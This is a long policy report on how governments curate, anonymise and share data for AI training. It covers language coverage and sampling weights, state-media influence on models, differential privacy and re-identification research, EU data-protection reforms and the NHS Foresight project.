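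Whether these schemes count as national data commons depends mostly on how many users they have and whether outsiders can learn the rules. Genesis, with 297 projects and a commitment to standard agreements, probably qualifies, provided that the department publishes those agreements and the projects actually use the shared data. Ukraine's offer is a borderline case because it is open in principle to many companies and allies, but outsiders cannot easily find out the requirements for acceptance. The data for South Korea's chosen teams do not qualify, however clear the rules, because four or five recipients are not "many outside users". Those data are better described as a subsidy, and AI Hub as the commons.

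## Curation and who decides what goes in

After a government decides who may use its data, it still has to prepare the data. Curation can make one kind of AI cheap to build and leave another without the data it needs, even though curators rarely forbid anything.

### Six steps

Curation involves roughly six steps: selection, digitisation, cleaning, labelling, documentation and removal. Projects repeat and reorder these steps, and each one suits some AI systems better than others.

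Euramis, a database of official translations shared by the EU institutions, is an example of how the selection of data can influence which AI gets built. It holds 2 billion sentences in 24 languages and grows by 400,000 sentences a day, according to *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* (Ellinides, 2026). Translation systems learn from sentences paired with their translations, so the European Commission first used the database to build machine translation. The Commission is now training language models on the same text, which suits them less well because laws and reports contain little everyday conversation.

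Which paper records are available as data depends on which ones a government pays to digitise. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) describes projects that used computer vision to turn planning documents and historical maps into geographic data. That data is much more useful to someone building a tool for planners than to someone who needs old medical notes.

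The same guidance divides data into bronze (raw), silver (cleaned) and gold (summarised). Gold data suit dashboards and quick answers but are generally unsuitable for training, because summarising removes the variation that a model learns from. For example, a hospital's average waiting time can't be used to train a model to predict which patients will wait longest. A department that publishes only averages therefore favours looking up figures over training models, perhaps without meaning to.

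Labels point developers towards a particular task. If radiologists outline the tumours on cancer scans, a developer can train a model to find tumours. To predict who will respond to chemotherapy, the developer would also need to know what happened to each patient afterwards.

A test set is also labelled data, and it gives developers a target. *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (Simperl, 2026) describes a set of 22,066 questions and answers based entirely on the UK government's website, gov.uk. One question is whether a parent can stop an ex-partner from getting a passport for their child. The ten models tested were often right but did worse on specialised topics, and their answers were much longer than gov.uk's. A developer who wanted a high score would work on those weaknesses, but would have no reason to improve the model's knowledge of French benefits.

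Documentation mostly helps software that has to find data for itself, and would help a transport economist who already knows the dataset much less. In another experiment Simperl reports, researchers used a language model to write new descriptions for 255 datasets from London's open data site. With these, searches ranked the right dataset first about 20% more often than with the publishers' own descriptions.

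Removing data can limit how developers test a model as well as what they train it on. The US government removed race and ethnicity from the public data on its own workforce in March 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*. Developers could still use the data to study staff turnover, but not to check whether a model's errors affected one racial group more than others.

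### The Open Data Institute's prototype

Much official data is still hard for AI to use. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit where Simperl is research director, built a small version of the National Data Library as a test. The ODI's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* describes how the team collected open datasets from six government sources, restructured them and demonstrated how AI agents could use the result. The work took four months, according to Sim in *UK's National Data Library Faces Data Quality Challenges in Early Trial*.

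The prototype, NDL-Lite, held more than 100,000 files but only 38 gigabytes of data, an average of about 380 kilobytes per file. These are mostly small files that an agent might look up, and they would add little to the pretraining of a large model.

Some of the tests went well. In one, described in Simperl's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, an agent combined data on electric vehicle chargers with transcripts of parliamentary debates and took under a minute to write a short report on business opportunities in rural charging.

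The team's search for crime statistics went badly. It returned files that looked relevant, but many came from individual councils and could not be combined into a national picture. An important Home Office dataset had not been updated since 2018, and although a newer version existed, the team couldn't get it through the programming interface of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Horton (2026), in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI*, adds that this made it hard to follow recorded crimes through to charges or convictions.

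When official data were hard to reach or interpret, the agents turned to news articles and commercial databases. They did much better with the ONS's own economic statistics, which had no attached metadata (structured descriptions of the data) but had clear titles and consistent formats. This suggests that publishers could fix a good part of the problem with little effort by giving files sensible names and using one date format.

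The ODI has campaigned for better public data for years, so it had some interest in finding faults. It also tested the catalogue before the June 2026 clean-up. But removing dead links doesn't make two councils count crimes the same way, and the crime example is specific enough to be convincing.

### Guidance and the National Archives pilot

The UK guidance builds on the ODI's own framework and groups its advice under four headings: technical formats, data quality and descriptions, the organisation that looks after the data, and law, security and ethics. Its advice on CSV, the plain table format behind many public files, is inconsistent. It says CSV is best avoided for large-scale AI, but then includes it in a list of recommended modern formats.

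Its examples are more informative than its principles. In one, a team needed more than a year to align privacy notices across departments before it could start using AI to analyse responses to public consultations, and better file formats would not have shortened that delay.

The National Archives pilot started from a much stronger position. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports that the first phase, which ended in April, found the archive's legislation and case law nearly ready for AI. The data were good, and the archive had skilled staff who understood them. Forty lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers then tried connecting AI to the legal data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that India's statistics office also uses. Early evidence suggested that this significantly improved the answers, but the announcement gives no figures.

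The team decided not to build a legal chatbot because the largest AI companies were already working on the same problem with far more money. It thought the government could contribute more by developing ways to check whether AI answers are trustworthy. If the government does this, whoever writes the legal test questions will have considerable influence over what developers try to improve.

### Which languages get enough text

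Governments most often say that curation will change AI when they discuss language policy. The European Commission counts 477 billion tokens of text already available through its language projects and calls this "comparable to leading AI training datasets". That comparison is generous, since *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an EU-funded release of about 30 trillion tokens of web text in almost 200 languages, including 584 billion tokens in French alone.

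The small languages need help far more than French does. According to the European Commission, Latvian makes up 0.09% of Common Crawl, a widely used archive of the web, and Maltese makes up 0.03%. The 12 least represented of the EU's 24 official languages together make up 2.4%. For its own language model, the Commission is using at least 1 billion tokens from Euramis for each small language. These tokens could more than double the text available in Irish or Maltese, if little of the Euramis text is already on the web. The EU's planned crowdsourcing for smaller languages could add more.

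A larger collection doesn't always contain more text in the right language. When fluent speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0, they found that the "Bosnian" text was mostly Serbian. In up to 25 of the smaller languages, many of them African, more than half the documents came from Bible websites. Even a small public archive of school books or local news could improve such a collection.

The gap between well-served and poorly served languages is even wider in India. Hindi is well served, and BharatGen's model covers 22 languages, the same number that the constitution lists for official support. The constitution's list omits Kokborok, which has roughly a million speakers in the north-eastern state of Tripura, and Pnar, which is spoken in Meghalaya, also in the north-east. *NE-BERT* (2026) reports training a model for nine of the region's languages on only 2,463 sentences of Kokborok and 1,002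 of Pnar. Each is less text than one novel, though other collections may hold more. For languages like these, Bhashini's method of recording people as they describe pictures is probably more useful than searching ministries for documents.

### Why new text can make almost no difference

Doubling the supply of Irish text would barely increase its share of training if developers sampled languages in proportion to their size. *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón et al., 2025) lists about 0.8 billion tokens of Irish and 17 trillion of English in one popular web collection. A developer who sampled from these two languages in proportion would give Irish about 0.005% of the training, and doubling the Irish text would raise that to about 0.009%.

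Developers can correct for this by giving small languages extra weight. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) sets out a common formula:

share of language l = nₗ^(1/τ) / Σ n^(1/τ)

Here nₗ is the amount of text in language l, the sum runs over all the languages, and τ is a number that the developer chooses. At τ = 1 the shares match the amounts of text. As τ rises, the shares become more equal. For a model trained on 1 trillion tokens of English and Irish, the results would be:

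| | 0.8 billion tokens of Irish available | 1.6 billion available |
|---|---|---|
| Irish tokens in training, τ = 1 | 47 million | 94 million |
| Irish share, τ = 2 | 0.68% | 0.96% |
| Irish tokens in training, τ = 2 | 6.8 billion | 9.6 billion |
| Times the model reads each Irish text, τ = 2 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Weighting increases the amount of Irish in training more than a hundredfold, while doubling the archive at most doubles it. But weighting works by repeating the same text, and earlier research found that the benefit falls quickly after about four passes. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) therefore capped repetition at six passes. According to *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), too much repetition makes a model memorise instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. If four passes is the useful limit, doubling the text from 0.8 billion to 1.6 billion tokens raises the amount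 of useful training from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion tokens. New text is therefore very useful to developers who weight Irish heavily but makes little difference to others.

Many developers don't weight small languages heavily. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of Southeast Asian languages, weighting small languages with a τ of 1.21 reduced English only from 94.3% to 89.7% of the training text, a share chosen to match Meta's Llama 2. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) shows why a company might avoid heavier weighting. It made a small model worse in its four largest languages and better in its smallest, where perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 3.55 to 3.22. The model's developers cared more about the large languages, so they gave the small ones no extra weight.

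A government that publishes text has a say in this decision only if it also pays for the model, as India does with BharatGen and the EU does with its own model. This is a good reason to fund training alongside data collection for the smallest languages.

### Labelling and quality standards in China

China has turned data labelling into a large industry. Xinhua reports that seven pilot cities, including Chengdu and Hefei, employ about 140,000 people to label data and had labelled more than 119 petabytes by the end of June 2026. That is around 850 gigabytes per worker, so most of the data, as in China's datasets generally, must be video, images and sensor readings rather than text, and software probably did some of the labelling. This kind of work favours robots, self-driving cars and factory inspection over chatbots.

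Large labelling programmes need common standards, because people disagree about even simple judgements. Two Czech speakers checked text for Oepen and colleagues under the same guidelines, but one marked 34% of the documents as unnatural and the other only 1%. China promises common standards in its dataset plan. The European Commission wants a European standard covering completeness, consistency, provenance, clear meaning and governance, and another for labelling.

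A quality standard can also include a political judgement. Hoffman pointed out that China's official definition of quality includes a "correct" viewpoint. The European Commission's list has no such criterion, although the Commission describes the Euramis text as "aligned with core European values". The two cases are very different, because Euramis consists of documents that the EU institutions produced anyway, while China's standard can apply to what other organisations write. But both governments evidently expect a dataset's content to affect how a model behaves.

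### What the United States has stopped collecting

Since 2025 the US government has shaped its data mainly by removing some of it. The Federation of American Scientists considers the often-reported figure of 3,000 lost datasets a poor measure, and traces it to a fall in the number of entries on Data.gov in early 2025. That number rose by 6,000 in one month that spring and fell by 2,000 the next, as agencies reorganised their websites.

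The federation's tracker includes only datasets that the federation can document have ended permanently. By July 2026 it had found 28, including the national survey of household food insecurity and a database of misconduct by federal law enforcement officers. Hundreds of other datasets continue but have lost variables, most often gender identity, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity. Most of the data that agencies took down to comply with the president's first-day orders later came back.

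Some of these endings would have happened under any president. The agriculture department, for example, dropped its survey of mink farms after years of decline in the industry. The federation thinks the survey was still worth keeping because mink farms had spread COVID between animals and people. Denice Ross, who leads the tracker's parent institute, was chief data scientist in the Biden administration and openly campaigns for federal data, according to FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026). But the tracker seems fairly trustworthy, because its count is much lower than most others and relies on primary evidence for each case.

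Losing twenty-eight products out of several hundred thousand datasets will make no measurable difference to a general chatbot. The damage is likely to be narrow and to grow over time. Developers can still train on old food insecurity data if someone kept a copy, but they will have no recent federal survey for training or testing a model that predicts which counties will need food aid in 2030.

Outsiders can sometimes rebuild a database that the government has terminated. The non-profit Climate Central did this for a database of billion-dollar weather disasters, hiring the government researcher behind it. Nobody outside the government could do the same for the police misconduct records.

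An agency must normally give public notice before it changes a survey's questions, but it can usually end the survey without notice unless a regulation requires the data. Measurements from satellites and sensors typically have no notice requirement.

### Can a state build its view of the world into models?

A government could skew a national data commons through selection alone. A culture ministry could digitise the newspapers that supported an old regime and leave the opposition's newspapers in boxes. Every page in the archive would be genuine, but a model trained on it would learn a one-sided history.

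The best evidence that this kind of influence works comes from state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies. Across countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom. Other differences between countries could explain this correlation, so the team looked more closely at China. They found state-coordinated news in training collections, and when they trained models further on such text, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government. This experiment is the strongest part because the researchers changed the training data themselves. Commercial models also answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

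Small languages are the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched a major web collection for pages from state-run or state-funded news outlets. These outlets supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 0.2% in Chinese. Not all of this is propaganda, since independent public broadcasters account for all the state media in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. The paper's "controlled" category also includes US government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia.

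Models that look up documents to answer questions have a similar weakness. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult about a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners.

Both studies concern news that developers scraped from the web, and nobody seems to have tested whether the curation of a national data commons has changed a model's politics. But the mechanism would be the same, and a commons could easily become the main source of text in a small language. The worry applies mainly to archives, schoolbooks, news and social statistics, since weather records and tumour scans offer little room for a political viewpoint.

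Defenders of public curation reply that private companies make the same kinds of choices and disclose less about them, which is largely true. The developers of Gamayun favoured large languages for their own reasons, and we know this only because they published the results. The European Commission notes that companies rarely report their data sources in detail. Some bias in private collections isn't deliberate. Among state media pages in English web crawls, Li and colleagues found that the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking web crawlers while controlled ones mostly stayed open. A public archive of independent journalism, licensed with the publishers' agreement, could help correct this.

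State curation still carries risks. A country usually has only one national archive, so users who distrust it can't switch to another the way they can switch between companies' models. Governments can also punish people for what they write, which lets them influence what gets written as well as what gets collected.

State curation is more visible only where the government publishes both the data and its reasons for including or excluding material. Anyone can inspect an open catalogue, but a customer of a Chinese licensed operator sees only the finished product. Even with open publication, people cannot trace changes if nobody keeps the earlier versions. The US Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight. Nobody had archived the report, so the Federation of American Scientists now cannot work out how the bureau reclassified the inmates.

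## Anonymisation standards and their cost to models

Before a government shares personal data such as medical or tax records, it also has to make it hard to tell whose they are, which always destroys some information. How much this worsens a model depends on whether the model would have learned anything from the missing details.

Whoever holds the key to pseudonymised data can still identify the people in them. Data are anonymised only if nobody can identify those people by any means reasonably likely to be used. Data protection law generally covers pseudonymised data but not anonymised data. A health service that could truly anonymise its records could put them in an open catalogue.

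### Removing identifiers

The simplest method is to delete details that directly identify a person. A US hospital can satisfy federal privacy rules by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and full dates. It may keep the year of an event, and the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover.

Reducing dates to the year can make records less useful for training a model. Someone trying to predict pancreatic cancer would want to know whether a patient's blood sugar rose three weeks or eleven months before the diagnosis, and they can't work this out from the year alone. MIMIC, a widely used collection of US intensive-care records, instead shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the intervals between events, but a model can no longer learn that many patients fell ill during the same epidemic.

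Deleting names also protects people less than it seems to, because ordinary facts can single someone out in combination:

- In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital data that the state had released without names. Six voters shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in the governor's postcode. Sweeney estimated that birth date, sex and postcode single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%.
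- Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied the film ratings of about 500,000 Netflix customers. Eight ratings with rough dates were enough to single out 99% of them, even if two of the eight were wrong.
- De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found that four times and places singled out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users.
- Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

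Australia's experience is the most relevant to a national data commons. In 2016 its health department published the medical billing records of about 2.9 million people on the government's open data portal. Researchers at the University of Melbourne soon worked out how to decrypt the codes that stood for doctors. The department withdrew the files, but this did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The team later showed that a few publicly known facts, such as the dates of an operation or a birth, could identify individual patients.

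These studies can overstate the danger, since a record can be unique without anyone knowing whose it is. El Emam and colleagues (2011) reviewed 14 attacks, which identified about a quarter of the people on average, but only two of the attacks were on data that met existing standards. Of those two, the one on health records correctly identified 2 of 15,000 patients. The review is old, though, and matching records has become much cheaper. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI agents could link up to 68% of pseudonymous online profiles to the right person, with nine in ten of their matches correct.

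### k-anonymity

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a stricter rule in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on all the details an outsider might already know, such as age, sex and district. With k = 10, the record of a 34-year-old man from a small town has to match at least nine others on those details. The publisher can do this by replacing "34" with "30 to 39" and the town with its region, and by deleting records that still have too few matches.

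The rule has two well-known weaknesses. If all ten people in a group have HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the group learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The rule also works badly for records with many details. Ten people may share an age band and a region, but they are very unlikely to share the same sequence of 100 prescriptions, tests and hospital visits. To meet the rule, a publisher would have to blur or delete almost everything that makes such a record useful for training.

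Statistical offices often apply a similar rule to tables of counts, by deleting any count below a minimum such as 10.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people in a different way, by limiting how much one person's record can affect what comes out of a computation. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results:

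Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ allows for a very small chance that the limit fails, and the simplest methods set it to zero. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with your record as without it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that you are in a cancer dataset. Seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most 15.5%. This limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, a guarantee that neither k-anonymity nor removing identifiers provides.

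To publish a count, a health service can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε = 0.5. The error is the same size for a rare disease as for a common one:

| Method | True count of 8 patients | True count of 1,000 patients |
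|---|---|---|
| Delete counts below 10 | Count disappears | No change |
| Noise with ε = 0.5 | Typical error of 35% | Typical error of 0.3% |
| Noise with ε = 0.05 | Typical error of 354% | Typical error of 2.8% |

The last row matters because privacy losses add up. Ten questions about the same patients at ε = 0.5 each could bring the total to 5. A health service that wanted to keep the total within 0.5 would have to answer each question at 0.05, which would make the count of 8 useless.

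### Why rare diseases and small minorities lose most

Training a model with differential privacy works much like adding noise to a count. In the usual method, from Abadi and colleagues (2016), the computer repeats three steps:

1. It works out how each person's record in a batch would change the model.
2. It shrinks any change above a fixed limit, so that no record can have much influence.
3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise and adjusts the model.

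The noise is much smaller than the combined effect of 1,000 patients whose records change the model in the same way, but if only 8 patients have a disease, it can easily hide whatever their records have in common. The limit on each record's influence makes this worse, since unusual records are often the ones that would change the model most.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to classify people by gender and found that differential privacy reduced its accuracy much more for Black faces than for white ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) tested differential privacy on models that read chest X-rays and predicted deaths in hospital. It greatly reduced accuracy, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) simulated trials of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin and found that adding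 enough noise to protect patients' genetic data would lead to more strokes, bleeding and deaths.

Better methods may not remove the problem entirely. Feldman (2020) proved that when data contain many rare types of example, a model sometimes has to memorise single examples to reach the best possible accuracy. In the extreme case, a disease appears only once in the training data, and a model can learn about it only by learning about that patient.

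National scale reduces the error, though. The 8 patients in one region might be 400 in the whole country, and the same noise would then cause an error of only 0.7%. This is a good argument for pooling records on rare diseases.

### Where the law draws the line

| Place | When data about a person count as anonymous |
|---|---|
| European Union | Nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, considering cost, time and technology |
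| United Kingdom | Much the same test. The regulator asks whether a "motivated intruder" without specialist skills could succeed |
| United States, health data | The holder has removed the 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert has found the risk very small |
| China | Nobody can identify the person, and nobody can reverse the process |
| India | The law has no definition of anonymised data |

The US list is easy to follow, but someone could still trace some records that meet it. The EU test tracks the actual risk much better, but it requires a health service to predict what strangers will be able to do. Its result can also change as technology improves.

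South Korea lets organisations use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public archives, so they are under less pressure to anonymise it.

#### The SRB judgment

In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses in website logs, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data could be personal even if only someone else held the key. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), data counted as personal if the organisation holding them could get the extra information needed to identify someone. Firms therefore treated large amounts of coded data as personal.

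The court was more lenient in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that whether such comments are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could realistically identify who wrote them. They remained personal data for the Board, which held the key to the codes and should have told people in advance that Deloitte might receive their comments. *Pseudonymisation* (Wery, 2025) calls it a key judgment for interpreting EU data protection law.

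This could help AI developers considerably, but less with health records than with short comments. A developer without the key may still recognise a patient from a rare diagnosis, an age and a date of surgery.

#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed adding the recipient's point of view to the definition of personal data. Europe's data protection authorities objected. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

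Member states dropped the new definition in February 2026. They also dropped a separate article that would have let the Commission set criteria for pseudonymisation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed both changes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) regretted the loss of the pseudonymisation article, because it would have given someone other than the data protection authorities a say in what counts as personal data.

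The governments changed their minds about AI training during the year. In April they opposed the Commission's article on the subject, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft mentioned it only in a recital, an explanatory note without the force of an article. Industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital did not give businesses enough certainty. By late September the Irish presidency had brought the article back.

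On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives the most detailed account of it:

- *Definition.* The wording of the definition of personal data stays the same.
- *Pseudonymised data.* A new Article 25a treats pseudonymised data as non-personal for a third party that cannot identify the person. If that party passes them to someone who can, data protection law applies again. A contractor processing data for someone else always remains covered.
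- *AI training.* A new Article 88 bis lets an organisation process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of a "legitimate interest". It does not need consent.
- *Safeguards.* Protective measures and the right to object apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis.
- *Sensitive data.* Health data and other sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally. A developer may not collect them on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

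People disagree about how much the AI article would change. Companies already rely on legitimate interest to train models, and *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts it as a gain that the law would confirm this. But *AI* (2026), from the privacy group noyb, calls the article a "digital expropriation" and interprets it as making AI companies' interests prevail automatically.

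Cornelißen's reading seems more plausible. The article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, under which a company must still weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. But noyb has a good point about the safeguards, which would apply to any such processing even without the new article. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* reports that the Commission had also proposed an unconditional right to object. The Council instead refers to the existing right, which a company can sometimes override.

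*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany objected to the treatment of trade secrets and wanted an impact assessment. Its vote doesn't mean that it opposes AI training, and noyb's *KI* (2026) describes it as asking for even looser rules on AI.

None of this is law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

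For a national data commons, the position would help most with archives that mention people in passing. A developer could train on parliamentary debates even if a few speakers had described their illnesses. To train on hospital records, developers would still need another legal basis, such as a permit under the European Health Data Space, because a dataset of cancer patients contains health data on purpose.

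Article 25a also fits that scheme awkwardly. A start-up with a permit never gets the key to the codes and faces a large fine if it tries to identify a patient, so it could argue that the records are not personal data in its hands. But the health regulation treats the start-up as responsible for personal data.

### India's data protection law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers data about anyone "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". Unlike EU law, it doesn't set out how to judge whether someone is identifiable, and it has no separate rules for pseudonymised data or for sensitive data such as medical records. A 2019 bill would have made it a crime to re-identify people without permission, but the 2023 Act left out that offence.

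The gap matters for AIKosh because it accepts only non-personal data. When the Ministry of Agriculture prepares its call-centre records, it can delete farmers' names and numbers, but it has to decide for itself whether a caller's village, crop and date of call would still identify someone. Another ministry could reasonably decide differently.

The Act exempts processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work meets official standards. Rules the government issued in November 2025 set these standards, which require organisations, among other things, to use only the data they need, keep them secure and delete them when the purpose ends. A university training a crop-disease model on farmers' calls would probably qualify. It's less clear whether a company building a commercial product would,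 since neither the Act nor the rules define research.

The rules gave organisations 18 months to prepare for the main duties, until May 2027, so there is little practice to judge them by.

### Measured costs to language models

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, provides the clearest evidence on differential privacy at scale. Google trained it from scratch with ε ≤ 2, which means that including any one piece of training text could make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus a tiny added probability, δ. Google judged the model roughly as capable as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

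The loss was much larger on general knowledge than on everyday physical reasoning. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, VaultGemma answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On PIQA, which tests physical reasoning, VaultGemma scored about 68% and Gemma 3 about 74%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Google also trained Gemma 3 by newer methods. But the pattern makes sense, because a model can learn that water flows downhill from thousands of documents, while an obscure battle may appear in only a few.

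VaultGemma repeated none of its training text when Google prompted it with the start of a passage. However, its differential privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. A patient's 15,000 words of hospital notes would fill about 20 sequences, so the guarantee for that patient could be as weak as ε = 40, which is too weak to give meaningful protection. A hospital would have to limit the influence of each patient's whole record, which would usually require more noise or many more patients.

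#### Clinical text without names

Removing names from doctors' notes does little harm to the models trained on them. The University of Florida and Nvidia built GatorTron, a clinical language model with up to 8.9 billion parameters, mostly from 82 billion words of de-identified notes, and it outperformed earlier clinical models on five tasks. Vakili and colleagues (2022) tested the effect more directly by training Swedish models on clinical notes with and without the personal details, and found that removing them did not harm performance on later tasks.

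This is expected, since a patient's surname is almost no help in predicting which drug will work. Alsentzer and colleagues (2019) found one exception. A model trained on notes with blanks in place of names did not get better at finding names in other notes, which matters to hospitals that want to de-identify their records automatically.

De-identified notes may still not be anonymous. Software can miss a name, and even with every name removed, a mention that the patient lost a leg in a well-known train crash can identify them.

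#### Synthetic records

A government can also train a generator on real records and release the artificial patients it produces. These are meant to have the same patterns as real patients but correspond to nobody. Stadler and colleagues (2022) tested this and concluded that synthetic data did not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods. Either the generator reproduced unusual patients closely enough to expose them, or it blurred them and lost useful information. Training a generator on 8 patients with a rare disease raises the same problem as publishing a count of them.

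Adding differential privacy to the generator gives a real privacy guarantee, but the noise again makes the data less useful. Realism is also hard to measure, a problem that *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026) examines for structured medical records. The artificial patients may have the right average age and number of diabetics even though the order of their diagnoses makes no medical sense.

Synthetic data work well for some purposes. Researchers can write and debug code on the Simulacrum, an artificial version of England's cancer registry. Officials can then run the code on the real records and check the results. A similar approach could save developers time in the EU's secure environments, because they would arrive with working software.

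### When a trained model is itself personal data

A model has memorised a record if someone can extract all or much of it from the model. Carlini and colleagues (2021) generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came word for word from the training data, and some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages repeated in training.

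Developers often repeat scarce data, such as text in small languages, so that a model learns more from it. Repeating the records of patients with rare diseases would help a medical model in the same way, but would also make it more likely to memorise those records.

A developer can test for memorisation by adding made-up records to the training data. If the trained model finds those records much more predictable than similar ones it has never seen, it has probably memorised real patients' records too. Lehman and colleagues (2021) tried something similar, putting invented names into intensive-care notes. With simple methods, they could recover little from the resulting model about which patient had which illness. The model was small and of a kind that does not normally write text, so the result is only mildly reassuring about newer systems.

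Methods for auditing newer systems are still developing. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to test whether large models trained on health records have memorised them. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues for similar audits of programs that generate synthetic patient records.

European regulators have disagreed about what memorisation means in law. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view that December. It said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if someone using reasonably likely means would be very unlikely to extract that data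 from the weights or obtain it by querying the model. The Board said regulators should assess this case by case.

The Board's approach is more convincing, since GPT-2 produced real phone numbers however its weights stored them. Under this approach, whether a model is anonymous depends on testing. The same model could count as personal data if its developer publishes the weights, and as anonymous if users can only get yes-or-no answers from it inside a hospital.

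### Foresight

NHS England tested many of these ideas with Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure environment on the records of about 57 million people. According to Becaris Publishing, the records covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, which works out to about 175 per person.

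| Standard | How Foresight compares |
|---|---|
| Removal of identifiers | Met. NHS England removed names and addresses |
| k-anonymity | Practically impossible, because almost nobody shares all 175 events with nine other people |
| Differential privacy | The researchers do not appear to have announced any such guarantee |
| Legal anonymity | Not met. The records were pseudonymised and remained personal data |

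The records were valuable because they were detailed. A k-anonymous version of them would have lost the sequences that Foresight was supposed to learn, and a version of Foresight trained with strong differential privacy might have predicted flu well but rare diseases badly. NHS England instead relied on the secure environment to protect patients.

Foresight then faced a dispute over permission to use patients' records. Each GP practice in England is legally responsible for its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Practices had supplied their data for research on COVID-19, but Foresight was meant to predict a very wide range of conditions. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs objected that nobody had consulted it. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reported on 8 June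 2025, about a month after the project's public announcement, that NHS England had paused it.

Little has happened since:

- In July 2025 the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It argued that NHS England could not show how it had approved this use of the data.
- In September the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, as ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records. It does not appear to have published a decision on the case.
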